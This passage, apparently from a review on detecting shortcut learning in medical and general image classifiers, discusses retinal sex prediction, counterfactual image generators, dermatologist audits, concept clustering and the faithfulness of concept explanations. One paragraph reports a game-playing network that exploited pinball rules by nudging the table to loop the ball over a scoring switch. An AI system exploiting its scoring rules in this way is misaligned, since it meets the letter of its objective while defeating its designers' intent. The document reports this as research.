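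Hormones are another possible explanation. Yamashita, Asaoka and colleagues (2026), in *Association between fundus sex index and hypertension, diabetes mellitus, and smoking*, note that similar measurements identified sex with 56.3% accuracy in children aged 8.5 and 73.1% at 11.5, about when puberty begins. They also found a more feminine index in women over 50 with diabetes or high blood pressure, and suggest that hormones may be involved. But only 27 women in the study had diabetes, and in a model that included sex, age and illness, only sex was related to the index.

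Dieck and colleagues tested a genetic explanation. Women normally have two X chromosomes and switch one off at random in each cell, which might leave a pattern in the retina. Women with Turner syndrome have only one X, so a network that relied on the pattern should have classified them as male. The network classified 33 of 36 photographs from these women as female, and the researchers dropped the idea.

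So the signal has several possible causes and no established one. This is the condition it meets least well.

### Camera and site

The case for an effect of equipment is much weaker here than it was for race, because a network can't infer a person's sex from the camera if the same type was used for everyone. The UK Biobank photographs all came from one camera model, as did those from Singapore, and in Qatar every photograph was taken in one building with one type of camera.

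The EyePACS clinics used different cameras, but this could explain only a little of the result there. Suppose two clinics of equal size have different cameras, and 60% of patients at one and 40% at the other are men. A network that recognised the camera perfectly, and used only that, would predict sex with an AUC of just 0.60.

Differences in the patients are another possibility. In *AI-Assisted identification of sex-specific patterns in diabetic retinopathy using retinal fundus images*, Delavari, Ozturan and colleagues (2025) matched men and women with diabetic eye disease by age, ethnicity, severity and blood sugar. Their best network still predicted sex with an AUC of 0.75 after training on just 2,071 photographs. The matching was imperfect (240 of the men were white, but only 136 of the women), and it didn't account for which camera was used.

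These controls can't exclude differences between men and women photographed with the same camera, such as make-up or how staff position them. The Singapore results count against make-up as the main signal. For people under 65, the AUC was 0.91 on photographs centred on the optic disc and 0.85 on photographs of the outer retina. It was 0.69 on 649 photographs without the disc, and there is no obvious reason why the effect of mascara would depend on whether the disc is in the frame. Betzler and colleagues conclude that the disc is the main structure the networks use. However, photographs without the disc were also rare in training, which could account for part of the drop.

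### Sex as a shortcut to other labels

Even if the sex signal is a real property of the eye, it can become a shortcut when the task is something else. Gerrits and colleagues trained a network to predict testosterone from photographs of the retina, and its predictions accounted for 54% of the variation between people. When they trained it on women or men alone, that fell to 3% for women and 4% for men. The original network had been predicting sex, which worked because men have more testosterone.

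Yamashita and colleagues (2026) found the same pattern for smoking. Smokers had a more masculine index than non-smokers (0.39 against 0.57), but the difference vanished within each sex. It arose because 69.5% of the men smoked and only 15.1% of the women did. Poplin and colleagues' prediction of heart attacks and other cardiac events may also partly reflect age and sex. Their network reached an AUC of 0.70. A standard risk calculator that includes age and sex reached 0.72, and adding the network's prediction to it left the AUC at 0.72.

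### What the measured features leave unexplained

The Kumejima index is the most complete set of hand measurements, and Yamashita and colleagues give its accuracy as 80.4%, against 97% for the Google networks. The 97% is an AUC, and the 80.4% probably is too, since they say in their methods section that they measured accuracy by AUC. The index averages 0.35 in one sex and 0.64 in the other, with a standard deviation of 0.23 in each. If it is normally distributed in each sex, these values would give an AUC of about 0.81 but only 74% correct classifications, which fits this reading.

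On that reading, in 100 random pairs of one man and one woman, the index would rank about 20 wrongly and the Google networks about 3. Raising the AUC from 0.80 to 0.97 would take nearly five independent sets of measurements, each as informative as all 42 together, by the formula for combining independent clues that applied to race. The best single feature from Delavari and colleagues, the number of points where vessels branch or end, gives an AUC of only about 0.58.

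These comparisons mix different populations. Nobody has tested the index outside Kumejima, so 0.80 may be too high, and a network trained on the Kumejima photographs might not reach 0.97 either. A fairer comparison would apply both to the same photographs, then measure how much adding the network's prediction to the index raises the AUC.

The network that Dieck and colleagues built was right 82.9% of the time on photographs whose colour differences they had largely removed, so some of the missing information isn't colour. They suspect further features that "remain unknown or even unconceivable to us". Delavari and colleagues acknowledge a gap in their own list of 14 hypotheses. Earlier studies had pointed to the macula, the region around the fovea, as a source of sex differences, but none of the hypotheses concerned its general appearance because the team didn't notice it in their network's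 pictures.

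## Altered images that show experts what a medical classifier uses

Delavari and colleagues found their candidate sex differences by altering retinal photographs until a network's prediction changed. Each altered photograph differed from the original in several ways, and the team could write down only the differences they noticed. In *Using generative AI to investigate medical imagery models and datasets*, Lang, Yaya-Stupp and colleagues (2023) tried to separate such changes so that experts could look at them one at a time. They tested the method on eight classifiers that used retinal photographs, photographs of the outside of the eye, or chest X-rays.

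### From a classifier to a set of animations

The first step is to train a classifier and test it on images it hasn't seen. Lang and colleagues aimed for an AUC of roughly 0.8 or more, because a classifier that has learned little offers few patterns to explain.

The second step is to train an image generator called StylEx, which *Explaining in Style* (2021) introduced. It is a generative adversarial network (GAN), in which one network draws images while another tries to tell them from real ones. An ordinary GAN may leave out a faint feature that the classifier depends on, since an image can look real without it, and then no image from that generator could reveal the feature. StylEx therefore adds an encoder $E$, which converts a real image $x$ into a list of numbers, and the generator $G$ has to redraw the image from that list. Training penalises the generator if the redrawn image looks different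 from the original, and also if the classifier $C$ gives it a different output:

$$L_{cls} = D_{KL}\left(C(x) \,\|\, C(G(E(x)))\right)$$

The penalty is 0 when the classifier's outputs for the real and redrawn X-rays match, and it grows as they move apart. Suppose the classifier gives a real X-ray a 0.90 probability of being abnormal. If the redrawn X-ray gets 0.88, the penalty is about 0.002. If the generator has smoothed away a small shadow and the redrawn X-ray gets 0.60, the penalty is about 0.23.

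The third step is a search. StylEx draws each image from 5,952 internal settings, or style coordinates, which tend to control separate visual properties. The researchers skipped the first 2,048 because these tended to make coarse and often unrealistic changes. They raised and lowered each of the others by four standard deviations, left everything else alone, and ran the classifier on the result. For a coordinate $j$ and a class $k$ with $N_k$ images, they computed

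$$P_{j,k} = \frac{1}{N_k} \sum_{x \in X_k} \mathbf{1}\left[\,|C(x_j) - C(x)| > 0.15\,\right]$$

where $x_j$ is the image redrawn with coordinate $j$ shifted. This is the share of images whose prediction moves by more than 0.15. They used 500 images from each class, and kept a coordinate if the share was above about 10% in both classes or about 20% in one. So a coordinate that moved the prediction for 60 normal X-rays and 70 abnormal ones would pass. A TCAV score counts only the direction of a tiny change, whereas this measure requires a change large enough to matter. The researchers also dropped coordinates whose effects on the two classes were inconsistent, since those tended to produce unnatural images.

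In the fourth step, a panel looks at animations in which one attribute grows and shrinks while the classifier's prediction changes. The panel for chest X-rays had seven members, including a radiologist, two machine learning engineers, and researchers who study the social causes of illness. The clinicians first described what was changing, then the social scientists added notes. Each member reviewed everything alone before the group met.

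The software shows a visual change and its effect on the prediction, leaving people to name the change and suggest a cause. In one case, something dark thickened along the eyelid as the predicted chance of low haemoglobin (the protein that carries oxygen in the blood) rose. The engineers called it "eye makeup". A clinician pointed out that women wear more makeup than men and tend to have less haemoglobin, and the panel narrowed the description to black eyeliner.

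### Known signs and unexpected confounders

| Task | Images | AUC | Attributes found | Discussed by the panel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cataract | Outer eye | 0.87 | 4 | 2 |
| Low haemoglobin | Outer eye | 0.79 | 5 | 2 |
| High long-term blood sugar | Outer eye | 0.70 | 3 | 2 |
| Sex | Retina | 0.94 | 6 | 1 |
| High blood pressure | Retina | 0.78 | 4 | 1 |
| Smoking | Retina | 0.71 | 3 | 1 |
| Any abnormality | Chest X-ray | 0.97 | 8 | 3 |
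| Black or not | Chest X-ray | 0.96 | 9 | 3 |

Four of the classifiers score below 0.8, and those for blood sugar and smoking are clearly below it. Their attributes explain predictions that are often wrong.

Seven of the 15 attributes that the panel discussed match signs that doctors already know, including the spokes that some cataracts form across the lens, widened retinal veins in smokers, narrowed retinal arteries in people with high blood pressure, and an enlarged heart in abnormal X-rays. These seven are positive controls, cases where the researchers knew what a working method should find, and they show that the method can recover real features. However, the panel members knew which condition each classifier predicted, which may have made its known signs easier to recognise.

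Others, most clearly the eyeliner, look like products of how the data came about. The researchers had also trained the classifier to predict sex, and thicker eyeliner also raised its prediction that the person was female. An engineer listing concepts for low haemoglobin might well have included pale eyelids and left out cosmetics.

A second confounder involves the corneal arcus, a pale ring that tends to appear around the iris with age. Thicker rings lowered the classifier's prediction of high blood sugar, which surprised the clinicians because blood sugar tends to rise with age. Researchers who knew the data and how the clinic worked suggested a reason. The photographs came from a screening programme that refers its sickest patients elsewhere, so the older people who remain are healthier than usual. When the team plotted blood sugar and eye disease against age, the data fitted this explanation.

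For chest X-rays, the exposure of the image affected whether the classifier called it abnormal. Lang and colleagues attribute this to underexposure in their abstract and discussion, but their results and the panel's notes describe overexposed, darker images. The second version is probably right, because the panel's explanation was that portable machines, which staff use at the bedside of patients too ill to stand, more often overexpose X-rays.

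The method also produced candidates for new findings. Paler eyelid margins raised the predicted probability of high blood sugar, possibly because diabetes affects the oil glands there. In the retina, more visible vessels in the choroid, the layer behind it, raised the predicted probability that a person was male. The panel noted that earlier research suggested the opposite, and suspected that differences in short-sightedness or pigmentation within this dataset explained the result. Lang and colleagues also report that more pigmentation raised the predicted probability of "female", and count this as further evidence of sex differences. These may be two descriptions of one attribute, because pigment hides the vessels behind it. The panel discussed only one of the six attributes found for sex, so the study doesn't close the gap between what people can measure in the retina and what networks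 can predict from it.

### Three attributes linked to race

Gichoya and colleagues had tested possible explanations for race prediction one at a time without finding the signal. Lang and colleagues trained a similar network on X-rays from the same Boston hospital and used the search to generate candidate attributes, three of which the panel discussed.

More conspicuous bones made the classifier more likely to predict that a patient was Black. This could reflect the difference in average bone density between racial groups, which Gichoya and colleagues had also considered. The panel declined to conclude that the difference is biological, because environment, nutrition and other unmeasured factors also affect bone.

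**Upper lungs.** Larger upper lungs lowered the prediction. They are a sign of chronic obstructive pulmonary disease, which some studies find less often among Black people. Other studies find that doctors screen Black patients for the disease less often. The panel knew of no racial difference in lung volume itself and considered the attribute a likely confounder.

Collarbones that sit higher relative to the lungs also lowered the prediction. They usually sit higher in portable X-rays, where the beam enters from the front. The panel expected high collarbones to raise the prediction, because Black patients go into hospital more often and so would have more portable X-rays. But in this dataset, 68.9% of Black patients' X-rays were taken from the front, compared with 75.9% of White patients', which fits the direction the network learned.

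Beam direction can explain only part of the network's performance. A classifier given only the beam direction would separate Black patients from the rest with an AUC of about 0.53, while the network reached 0.96. The panel said the collarbone effect needs further investigation.

The network's output changes when the bones change, which is direct evidence of reliance that the tests of single explanations couldn't provide. These results don't show how much of the 0.96 score comes from the three attributes together. Researchers could estimate that by rebalancing the X-rays so that an attribute no longer differs between the groups, then training a new network and measuring how far its score falls.

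### Where a feature can slip through

The classifier penalty encourages the generator to draw whatever the classifier uses, but doesn't guarantee it, because a different cue might also produce the right output. For example, a generator that can't draw a faint texture could slightly enlarge the heart instead, and the panel would see an enlarged heart. The penalty for differing from the original image makes such a substitution less likely, but a small one could still pass.

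The search tests one coordinate at a time, so it can miss the many weak clues that a network that predicts race may be combining. If the clues are independent and each alone has an AUC of 0.54, shifting one of them by four standard deviations could never move the prediction by 0.15, so all of them would fail the test. The number of attributes that pass also doesn't show how many features a classifier uses, because the researchers adjusted the cut-offs for each classifier to leave about ten.

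The panel had time for only 15 of the 42 attributes that passed. One expert per field chose them, favouring attributes that were easy to see, did not repeat others, and looked physically plausible. These are reasonable ways to save the panel's time, but favouring visible and plausible attributes works against finding shortcuts, which may be hard to see and often have no physical connection to the disease. The researchers published expert descriptions of the full list, so others can examine the rest.

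Experts may not be able to name an attribute even when they are shown it. Animation helps with features that are too subtle to notice in a still image, because it exaggerates them and sets them in motion. But Lang and colleagues report cases in which the experts saw a change and couldn't describe it clearly or give a reason for it. The panel didn't have to agree, and the researchers recorded every plausible explanation. Because panel members read the clinicians' notes before adding their own, the study can't measure how often they would have agreed independently.

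The altered images are good evidence of what the classifier responds to, but much weaker evidence about medicine. If thicker eyeliner raises the predicted chance of low haemoglobin, the classifier is responding to something in those images. Identifying that feature as eyeliner is a human judgement, and one coordinate may change two things at once. Showing that the named feature is linked to the disease requires separate data. Lang and colleagues say their method was not designed to establish causes. For the eyeliner, the panel suggested splitting the data by sex and checking whether the association remains.

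### Blinded dermatologists and five skin classifiers

In *Dissection of medical AI reasoning processes via physician and generative-AI collaboration* (*Nature Biomedical Engineering*, December 2023), DeGrave, Cai and colleagues handled the human part more strictly. They audited five classifiers that distinguish melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer, from harmless lesions that resemble it. Two were smartphone apps for the public, and a later version of a third was approved in Europe, according to the Allen School's account of the work, *More than skin deep* (2024).

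For each photograph of a lesion, a generator produced one version that the classifier classified as benign and another that it classified as malignant. The researchers had adapted an existing generator that compared its images only with real images of the target class, which can add irrelevant details. If most malignant photographs included a ruler, the generator might add a ruler even though the classifier ignored it. Their version compares its images with real images of every class, so it is much less likely to change anything that doesn't affect the prediction.

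Unlike StylEx, this method can change several attributes in one image, so the researchers used many image pairs to tell them apart. Two dermatologists each assessed 960 pairs, covering 192 lesions for each of the five classifiers, which would take about 24 hours at the reported pace of 20 pairs per half hour. They didn't know which image the classifier had called malignant or which classifier they were auditing. For the first 100 pairs, they typed any difference they noticed in their own words, so the audit didn't need a predefined list of concepts. The team grouped those phrases into a menu for the remaining pairs, and the dermatologists could still add new ones.

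Darker pigment in the lesion was the most common difference between paired images for every classifier, and four of the five treated it as a sign of melanoma, as a dermatologist would. The fifth treated it as a sign against melanoma in images taken through a dermatoscope (a magnifying instrument for skin), which were absent from its training data. The classifiers also responded to features of the surrounding skin, including hair, skin texture and a pink tint. For one classifier, the dermatologists noted a pinker background in 42% of pairs.

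DeGrave and colleagues then tested the pink tint without the generator, by shifting the colour of 20,260 real photographs and running all five classifiers on them. Making an image pinker moved one classifier's prediction towards benign and another's towards malignant, as the dermatologists' notes had suggested. The largest change in any output was a drop of 0.17. This is stronger evidence than the panel's view of the eyeliner, because the researchers tested the feature people had named by altering it themselves. They could run this test only for colour, since no existing tool reliably adds or removes a feature such as an irregular pigment pattern without changing the rest of the image.

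The study reports how often each dermatologist and each classifier agreed on which image of a pair looked more malignant. Agreement was highest for one of the phone apps, although other classifiers were more accurate, and below chance for the classifier that reversed the meaning of dark pigment. These figures measure whether a classifier judges lesions as a dermatologist does, not how often the two dermatologists gave the same name to the same change. The study averages the two sets of notes, so an attribute that one dermatologist saw in 40% of pairs and the other never saw would score 20%.

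Experts can also agree on a feature that has more than one possible cause. The dermatologists often noted darker background skin in the images that classifiers called malignant. The classifiers may be responding to skin tone, lighting, or both, and the researchers couldn't tell which because the generator may blend them. Either would be a problem for patients with dark skin. The method still revealed a possible shortcut involving skin tone, which nobody had listed as a concept to test.

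The dermatologists could record only what they could see and describe, as DeGrave and colleagues acknowledge. Their notes would rarely include a small change that has a large effect on the prediction, and would probably omit a feature that seldom appears in the photographs. In his doctoral thesis, *Auditing the Reasoning Processes of Medical-Image AI*, DeGrave (2024) describes evidence from several groups that medical networks use "AI-specific" attributes that people struggle to recognise, but he leaves open whether people could learn to see them. He avoided TCAV partly because he doubted that every concept corresponds to a direction in the network's activations, an assumption that altered images don't need.

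### Diffusion models

GANs work best on images taken in a standard way, such as X-rays. Lang and colleagues expected theirs to work poorly on ordinary skin photographs, whose backgrounds and lighting vary widely. Training one of their GANs took eight days on specialised chips. Several newer systems use diffusion models, which generate an image by removing noise step by step.

*Development and validation of an AI algorithm* describes a method for retinal images in which gradients from a disease classifier steer a diffusion model. The method can add signs of disease to a healthy eye while keeping the vessels and optic disc recognisable as the same patient's. Ophthalmologists and AI researchers judged how realistic the results looked. Realism matters because experts can't interpret an image full of artefacts, but a realistic image may still be unfaithful to the classifier by leaving out a feature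 it uses. An expert persuaded by the image has less reason to look for that feature.

*Counterfactual Diffusion Models Provide Interpretable Explanations of Artificial Intelligence Models in Pathology* presents MoPaDi, a tool that alters images of tumour tissue to reveal features associated with a classifier's predictions. According to the article, heatmaps can lead researchers to overestimate a model because they see what they expect to see. Experts who name changes in altered images can make the same mistake, which is a good reason to blind them, as DeGrave and colleagues did.

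*Conditional Diffusion Models are Medical Image Classifiers that Provide Explainability and Uncertainty* (2025) uses a diffusion model as the classifier. The model reconstructs an image once under each possible diagnosis and predicts the diagnosis that gives the smallest error. It can also redraw a melanoma as a healthy lesion, or an X-ray with fluid around the lungs as one with less fluid. The paper argues that this makes shortcuts identifiable, but both examples show diseases whose signs doctors already know. The model also explains only its own predictions, so the engineer who received a finished ResNet-50 for knee X-rays would have to replace it to use this method, and the new model might rely on different shortcuts.

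## Grouping images or features first and naming the groups afterwards

The dermatologists who audited skin classifiers for DeGrave and colleagues each compared hundreds of pairs of images. Software can reduce that work by sorting a whole collection into groups, so that people only have to examine and name the groups, without listing concepts beforehand.

### Clustering heatmaps of horses

Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019), in *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, compared a neural network with an older type of model, a Fisher vector classifier, on the 9,963 photographs of PASCAL VOC 2007. Both classifiers recognised horses well.

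To find out which pixels each classifier used, the researchers started from its output score and passed the score back, layer by layer, to the pixels. Each unit shares its relevance $R_j$ among the units that feed it, in proportion to their contributions $z_{ij}$:

$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{z_{ij}}{\sum_{i'} z_{i'j}} R_j$$

If a unit has a relevance of 3 and its two inputs contributed 4 and 2, the inputs receive relevances of 2 and 1. The resulting pixel scores add up to the classifier's output.

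The neural network's heatmaps marked the horse and rider. For some photographs, the Fisher vector heatmaps marked the lower left corner, which contained a source tag, a line of text crediting the photograph. About a fifth of the horse photographs had such a tag, which nobody had noticed. When the researchers cut the tag out, the Fisher vector classifier could no longer recognise the horse, while the neural network's output barely changed. When they pasted the tag onto a photograph of a Ferrari, the Fisher vector classifier changed its answer from "car" to "horse". Because these tests altered the image and measured the output, they are direct evidence that the Fisher vector classifier relied on the tag.

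The paper's title refers to Hans, a horse that seemed to do arithmetic. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* recounts that Hans was reading his questioners' faces and couldn't answer when he couldn't see them.

Checking heatmaps one at a time is slow, so Lapuschkin and colleagues automated part of the work in a method called Spectral Relevance Analysis:

1. Compute a heatmap for every image of a class.
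2. Shrink the heatmaps to one small, uniform size.
3. Link each heatmap to the ones most like it, and look for groups with many links inside them and few between them.
4. Estimate the number of groups from the eigenvalues, a series of numbers calculated from the links. There is one value near zero for each well-separated group, followed by a jump. Values of 0, 0.01, 0.02, 0.03 and 0.40, for example, would suggest four groups.
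5. Show the groups to a person.

The method found four groups of horse heatmaps. One marked the horse and rider, and another marked hurdles and other riding scenery. The other two marked the source tag, one in upright photographs and one in wide photographs.

The researchers already knew about the tag, so this result shows only that the method can recover a known shortcut. The result for aeroplanes is better evidence that it can find unknown ones. The neural network accepted only square images, so the software padded the edges of the others. In aeroplane photographs the padding was mostly plain blue, and the network had learned to use it. The researchers had looked through heatmaps for all 20 classes without noticing this. The eigenvalues for aeroplanes then indicated distinct groups of heatmaps, one of which highlighted the padding. Changing the padding method strongly affected the network's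 output. A list of things that appear in photographs would probably not have included the padding, because the team's own software had added it.

### Clustering pieces of images

A heatmap shows where the evidence is in an image but doesn't identify it. *Towards Automatic Concept-based Explanations* (Ghorbani, Zou and colleagues, 2019) introduced ACE, a method that groups pieces of the images themselves. ACE takes 50 images of one class and cuts each of them three times, into 15, 50 and 80 segments, to capture objects, parts and textures, which produces about 7,250 segments. It resizes each segment to fill the network's input, records the network's activations at a late layer, and sorts the segments into 25 clusters by the similarity of their activations. It then keeps the 40 segments nearest to the centre of each cluster, drops clusters that are too rare, and runs TCAV on the remaining clusters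 as if a person had supplied them as concepts.

Ghorbani and colleagues applied ACE to 100 ImageNet classes. For police vans, the lettering on the van scored high and the asphalt did not. For basketball, the players' jerseys scored higher than the ball. The clusters also looked coherent to people. When 30 participants had to find the odd one out among six images, they were right 99% of the time for ACE's clusters and 97% for hand-labelled concepts.

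### Describing every image in words

Both of these methods leave the naming to a person. Xiang, Zhang and Mao (2026), in *S²COPE*, had a vision-language model, which takes images and produces text, write the descriptions. For each unlabelled image, the model writes 16 candidate descriptions. CLIP, which can compare text with images, then scores how well each description $c$ fits its own image $x$ compared with the others in the batch:

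$$R(c,x) = \log \frac{\exp(t_c \cdot v_x / \tau)}{\sum_{x'} \exp(t_c \cdot v_{x'} / \tau)}$$

Here $t_c$ and $v_x$ are CLIP's vectors for the text and the image, and $\tau$ is a constant set to 0.07. In a batch of two images, a phrase with a similarity of 0.30 to its own image and 0.23 to the other scores −0.31, while a phrase that fits both equally well scores −0.69. Further training pushes the model towards the higher-scoring descriptions, and the cycle repeats ten times.

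Xiang and colleagues trained the model on nature photographs, then applied it unchanged to 29,967 photographs of skin lesions. Some photographs of benign lesions include coloured calibration patches, so a classifier can learn to associate the patches with benign lesions. The model produced phrases such as "green circular patch", "orange circular marker" and "round sticker-like texture", although nobody had given it any artifact names.

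To remove the shortcut, the researchers grouped the phrases into clusters, chose ten clusters, and flagged images that strongly matched any of them. Of the flagged images, 95.5% had patches, and the flagged images included 83.4% of all images with patches. The researchers deleted the 6,463 flagged images and retrained the classifier. Pasting patches onto malignant lesions that the classifier had identified correctly changed its prediction to benign for 74.9% of them before the deletion and 59.9% afterwards.

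The shortcut became weaker but was still strong. Given the precision and recall, roughly 1,200 patch images stayed in the training data, which may be enough for the classifier to learn the shortcut. The improvement may also come partly from a change in class balance. Nearly all the deleted images showed benign lesions, so malignant ones became relatively more common, which could make the classifier less likely to predict "benign" for any image. Deleting the same number of benign images without patches would show how much of the improvement this explains.

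### Comparing a model's weights with a reference dataset

The other methods group images or describe them. Chen, Li and Peng (2026), in *"World Knowledge" in the Weights*, looked for shortcuts among the features inside vision transformers, a type of network that processes an image as a sequence of small squares. They trained a second network to imitate part of each transformer's computation with only a few features active at a time, much as a sparse autoencoder reconstructs a model's internal state from a few features. People then name each feature from the images that activate it most.

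The weights of the second network show how strongly one feature feeds into another. For each class, the researchers took the feature with the most influence on the class score and compared two quantities for every feature leading to it. One was the weight of the connection. The other was how often both features were active together in images of the class, which came from ImageNet and two other photograph collections. Their labels depend on the combination:

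| | Often active together | Rarely active together |
|---|---|---|
| **Large weight** | Causal | Spurious |
| **Small weight** | Non-discriminative | No label |

In a transformer trained on ImageNet, the search flagged graffiti as a shortcut for freight cars and bird feeders as a shortcut for hummingbirds. Earlier researchers had already found both.

The method defines a shortcut as a feature that the model relies on but that rarely accompanies the class in an unbiased environment, so it needs a nearly unbiased reference dataset. Chen and colleagues combined three collections to reduce the bias of any one of them, which is reasonable for freight cars. The engineer with the knee X-ray model would find such a dataset much harder to assemble. If all her images come from the hospital whose tag the model uses, the tag often appears with arthritis and has a large weight, so the method would label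 it "causal". The method could also make the opposite error and label a real sign of a disease "spurious" because the sign is rare but has a large weight.

Chen and colleagues warn that two features can have a large weight between them even though they are rarely active together, because many features share the same channels. They correct for this when mapping the network by multiplying each weight by how often the two features are active together. Flagged features have a similar profile, so some flags could be side effects of interference from shared channels. Removing a flagged feature and measuring the change in the class score would help show whether its flag is a side effect.

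### Looking a shortcut up in a fixed bank

*Discover and Cure* (Wu, Yuksekgonul and colleagues, 2023) also groups images, but it takes the group names from a bank of 224 concepts fixed in advance. An image model generated 200 pictures of each concept. As in TCAV, each concept becomes a direction $v_i$ in the network's activations.

The method assumes that the influence of a shortcut varies across the training data, while the influence of a proper feature stays about the same. It splits the images of each class into clusters and combines clusters from different classes into $k$ groups, called environments. For each environment $j$, it computes $m_j$, the gradient that shows how those images alone would change the weights for the class. The concept's sensitivity is the variance

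$$S_i = \text{Var}\left(v_i \cdot m_1, \ldots, v_i \cdot m_k\right)$$

If "bed" has values of 0.9, 0.1, 0.8 and 0.2 for the class "cat" in four environments, its sensitivity is 0.125. If a cat's shape has a value of 0.5 in all four, its sensitivity is 0. During training, the method blends pictures of the sensitive concepts into images of other classes, so that a bed no longer predicts a cat.

This procedure can only output names that are in the bank. Wu and colleagues compared its results on skin photographs with seven known artifacts. The ruler had the strongest statistical link to the diagnosis, but "ruler" wasn't in the bank. The three most sensitive concepts were "dotted", "stripes" and "stained", which the researchers match with gel bubbles, rulers and ink, respectively. They count it as a strength that the method found something similar to the missing concept.

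They also deliberately removed "sofa" and "bed" from the concept bank. The top three concepts for "cat" changed from wrinkle, bed and curtain to fireplace, bedrooms and paisley, and accuracy for the worst-performing group fell by only 0.2 percentage points. This is a mild test, because "bedrooms" was still in the bank.

One advantage of a concept bank over discovered groups is that every result comes with a name and a set of example pictures. An auditor can run the same test on another model and compare the scores.

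### Shortcuts that never form a group

A discovery method can miss a shortcut at the grouping stage, before anyone tries to name it. In the horse images, the tag sat in a consistent place, so the heatmaps resembled each other. If the tag had appeared anywhere in the picture, the heatmaps would have highlighted different places and might not have formed a group.

ACE would probably have discarded the source tag. It keeps a cluster if the segments come from more than half of the 50 images, if they come from more than a quarter of the images and number over 50, or if they number over 100. About ten of 50 horse photographs would have a tag. If each of the three segmentations produced one segment with the tag, the cluster would have about 30 segments from a fifth of the images, and would fail all three rules. Ghorbani and colleagues use these rules to remove accidental clusters, such as a patch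 of grass from a single photograph, but many shortcuts also appear in only some of a class's images. ACE mostly missed even the tags that Adebayo and colleagues planted on every image of a class, because its segmentation usually failed to isolate them.

*Discover and Cure* has trouble with shortcuts that are too common. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that if every cat photograph contained a bed, their method couldn't tell whether the cat or the bed defined the class. The planted hospital tag poses the same problem because it appears on every pre-puberty X-ray and no others.

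### Convincing groups that don't account for the output

Coherent groups may still leave out much of what the network computes. In *Measuring the (Un)Faithfulness of Concept-Based Explanations*, Kumar and Ahuja (2026) tested seven methods that discover concepts without supervision. They multiplied the amount of each concept in an image by its importance score, added up the results to predict the network's output, and measured how far this prediction was from the actual output.

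Kumar and Ahuja first tested existing measures of faithfulness. One gave a perfect score to explanations whose importance scores they had replaced with random numbers. Another rated fully random concepts above a perfect explanation, giving the random concepts 97.6% agreement on the top class and the perfect explanation 9.0%. They also reject tests that delete a concept and watch the model get worse, because a picture with pieces painted over may be unlike anything the network has seen. This objection applies to ACE's evidence that its concepts matter. Greying out the five highest-scoring concepts made the network misclassify over 80% of the images it had got right, but the grey itself may have caused some of those errors.

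Kumar and Ahuja's measure compares the network's probabilities for all classes with the explanation's. If the network gives three classes 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, and the explanation gives them 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1, the error is 0.2, the share of probability that the explanation assigns to the wrong classes. For a ResNet-50 that recognises 101 kinds of object, with five concepts per class, errors ranged from 0.195 for a sparse autoencoder to 0.932. ICE, a successor to ACE, matched the network's top class for 98.9% of images but had an error of 0.628.

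Kumar and Ahuja conclude that none of the seven methods they tested is faithful. Their test is strict because it also counts errors on classes that the network considers unlikely, and an explanation limited to five concepts will always lose some information. They tested only the final layer and did not include ACE. For detecting shortcuts, the scores matter less than how ICE and two other methods match the network's output, which they do partly by adding a residual. This residual contains whatever the concepts leave out, and it can't be shown to the user. A shortcut that no concept captures could influence the output through the residual while the user sees five sensible concepts and a correct prediction.

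### Mixed groups and wrong names

A group can also contain more than one cause. The horse heatmaps that marked hurdles also marked other parts of the riding scene, and the clustering doesn't show which of these the classifier needed. ACE can also split one cause across several groups. For one class it returned separate concepts for wavy, calm and shiny water, so an auditor might count one cause three times. ACE measures similarity by the network's activations, and Ghorbani and colleagues note that image segments with similar activations may not look similar to people.

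People don't always give the same group the same name. When Ghorbani and colleagues asked participants to describe a cluster in one word, on average 56% used the most common word or a synonym. For one cluster, 19 people wrote "human" or "person" and 8 wrote "face" or "head". These names lead to different follow-up tests, since a photograph can show a person from behind, with no face visible.

Names from a fixed concept bank could falsely reassure an auditor by describing a real shortcut in the wrong words. An auditor who reads that a skin classifier is sensitive to "dotted", "stripes" and "stained" may conclude that it responds to the lesion, because moles and melanomas can have dots and streaks, when it may depend on a ruler lying beside the lesion. Looking at the images that match "stripes" most strongly would probably expose the ruler.

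A wrong name for a group will often fail a direct test. Lapuschkin and colleagues could check their reading of the heatmaps by cutting out the source tag and pasting it onto a car. An auditor who had named the group "lower left corner" or "dark grass" would find that changing that feature had little effect on the model's predictions. This test is much harder for a feature that can't be cut out, such as a texture.

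### Correct names that raise no alarm

Someone still has to decide whether a correctly named feature is a shortcut. ACE ranked jerseys as the most important concept for recognising basketball, and Ghorbani and colleagues found jerseys in 48 of the 50 training images they checked. Jerseys are related to basketball, so whether they count as a shortcut depends on whether the model will have to recognise games where players may not wear them, such as a game in a park.

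Lapuschkin and colleagues found a similar case in a network that played a pinball video game. Its heatmaps did not highlight the flippers. The network had learned to nudge the table so that the ball rolled back and forth over a scoring switch indefinitely, without triggering the game's tilt penalty. They call this rational under the software's rules, although a real machine would end the game after a few hard shoves.

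For skin photographs, Xiang and colleagues used patch labels to choose the ten clusters, ranking all the clusters by how well they separated images in the patch collection from the others. The phrases themselves were produced without these labels. An auditor who lacked them would have to read through the clusters and recognize "round sticker-like texture" as suspicious. She could instead rank the clusters by how well they predict the diagnosis, but that would bring up every real sign of a benign lesion along with the patches.

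Xiang and colleagues' evaluation of their phrases also works against finding shortcuts. They told the human judges that any information about the background was low quality, and told the language model judge to disregard background, lighting, camera style and image quality. That makes sense for descriptions of birds and plants, but hospital tags, rulers, photographic exposure and padding all belong to the categories the judges had to ignore.

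Chen and colleagues also needed prior knowledge to remove a shortcut. They used Waterbirds, a set of bird pictures in which most landbirds appear against land and most waterbirds against water. They compared the features active on land backgrounds with those active on water backgrounds and switched off the ones that weren't common to both. Accuracy for waterbirds on land rose from 48% to 71%, while switching off random features cut it to 22%, which is good evidence that they had found the right features. But they could only make the comparison because they already knew the background was the shortcut and had images sorted by background.

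## Sparse autoencoders as a source of concepts nobody listed

Clustering puts each image in a single group, but one X-ray can show a worn joint, a hospital tag and heavy exposure. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a network that represents another model's internal state as a combination of a few features from a long list, so one input can have several features. It learns the list from unlabelled data. Chen and colleagues used a method closely related to the SAE to look for shortcuts in vision transformers.

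### Encoder, decoder and sparsity

Movva, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Hypothesis Generation*, trained SAEs on text embeddings, which are lists of numbers that a language model produces to represent a text. Each embedding $e$ had 1,536 numbers. The encoder turns it into $M$ feature values, $z$, and the decoder tries to rebuild the embedding from them:

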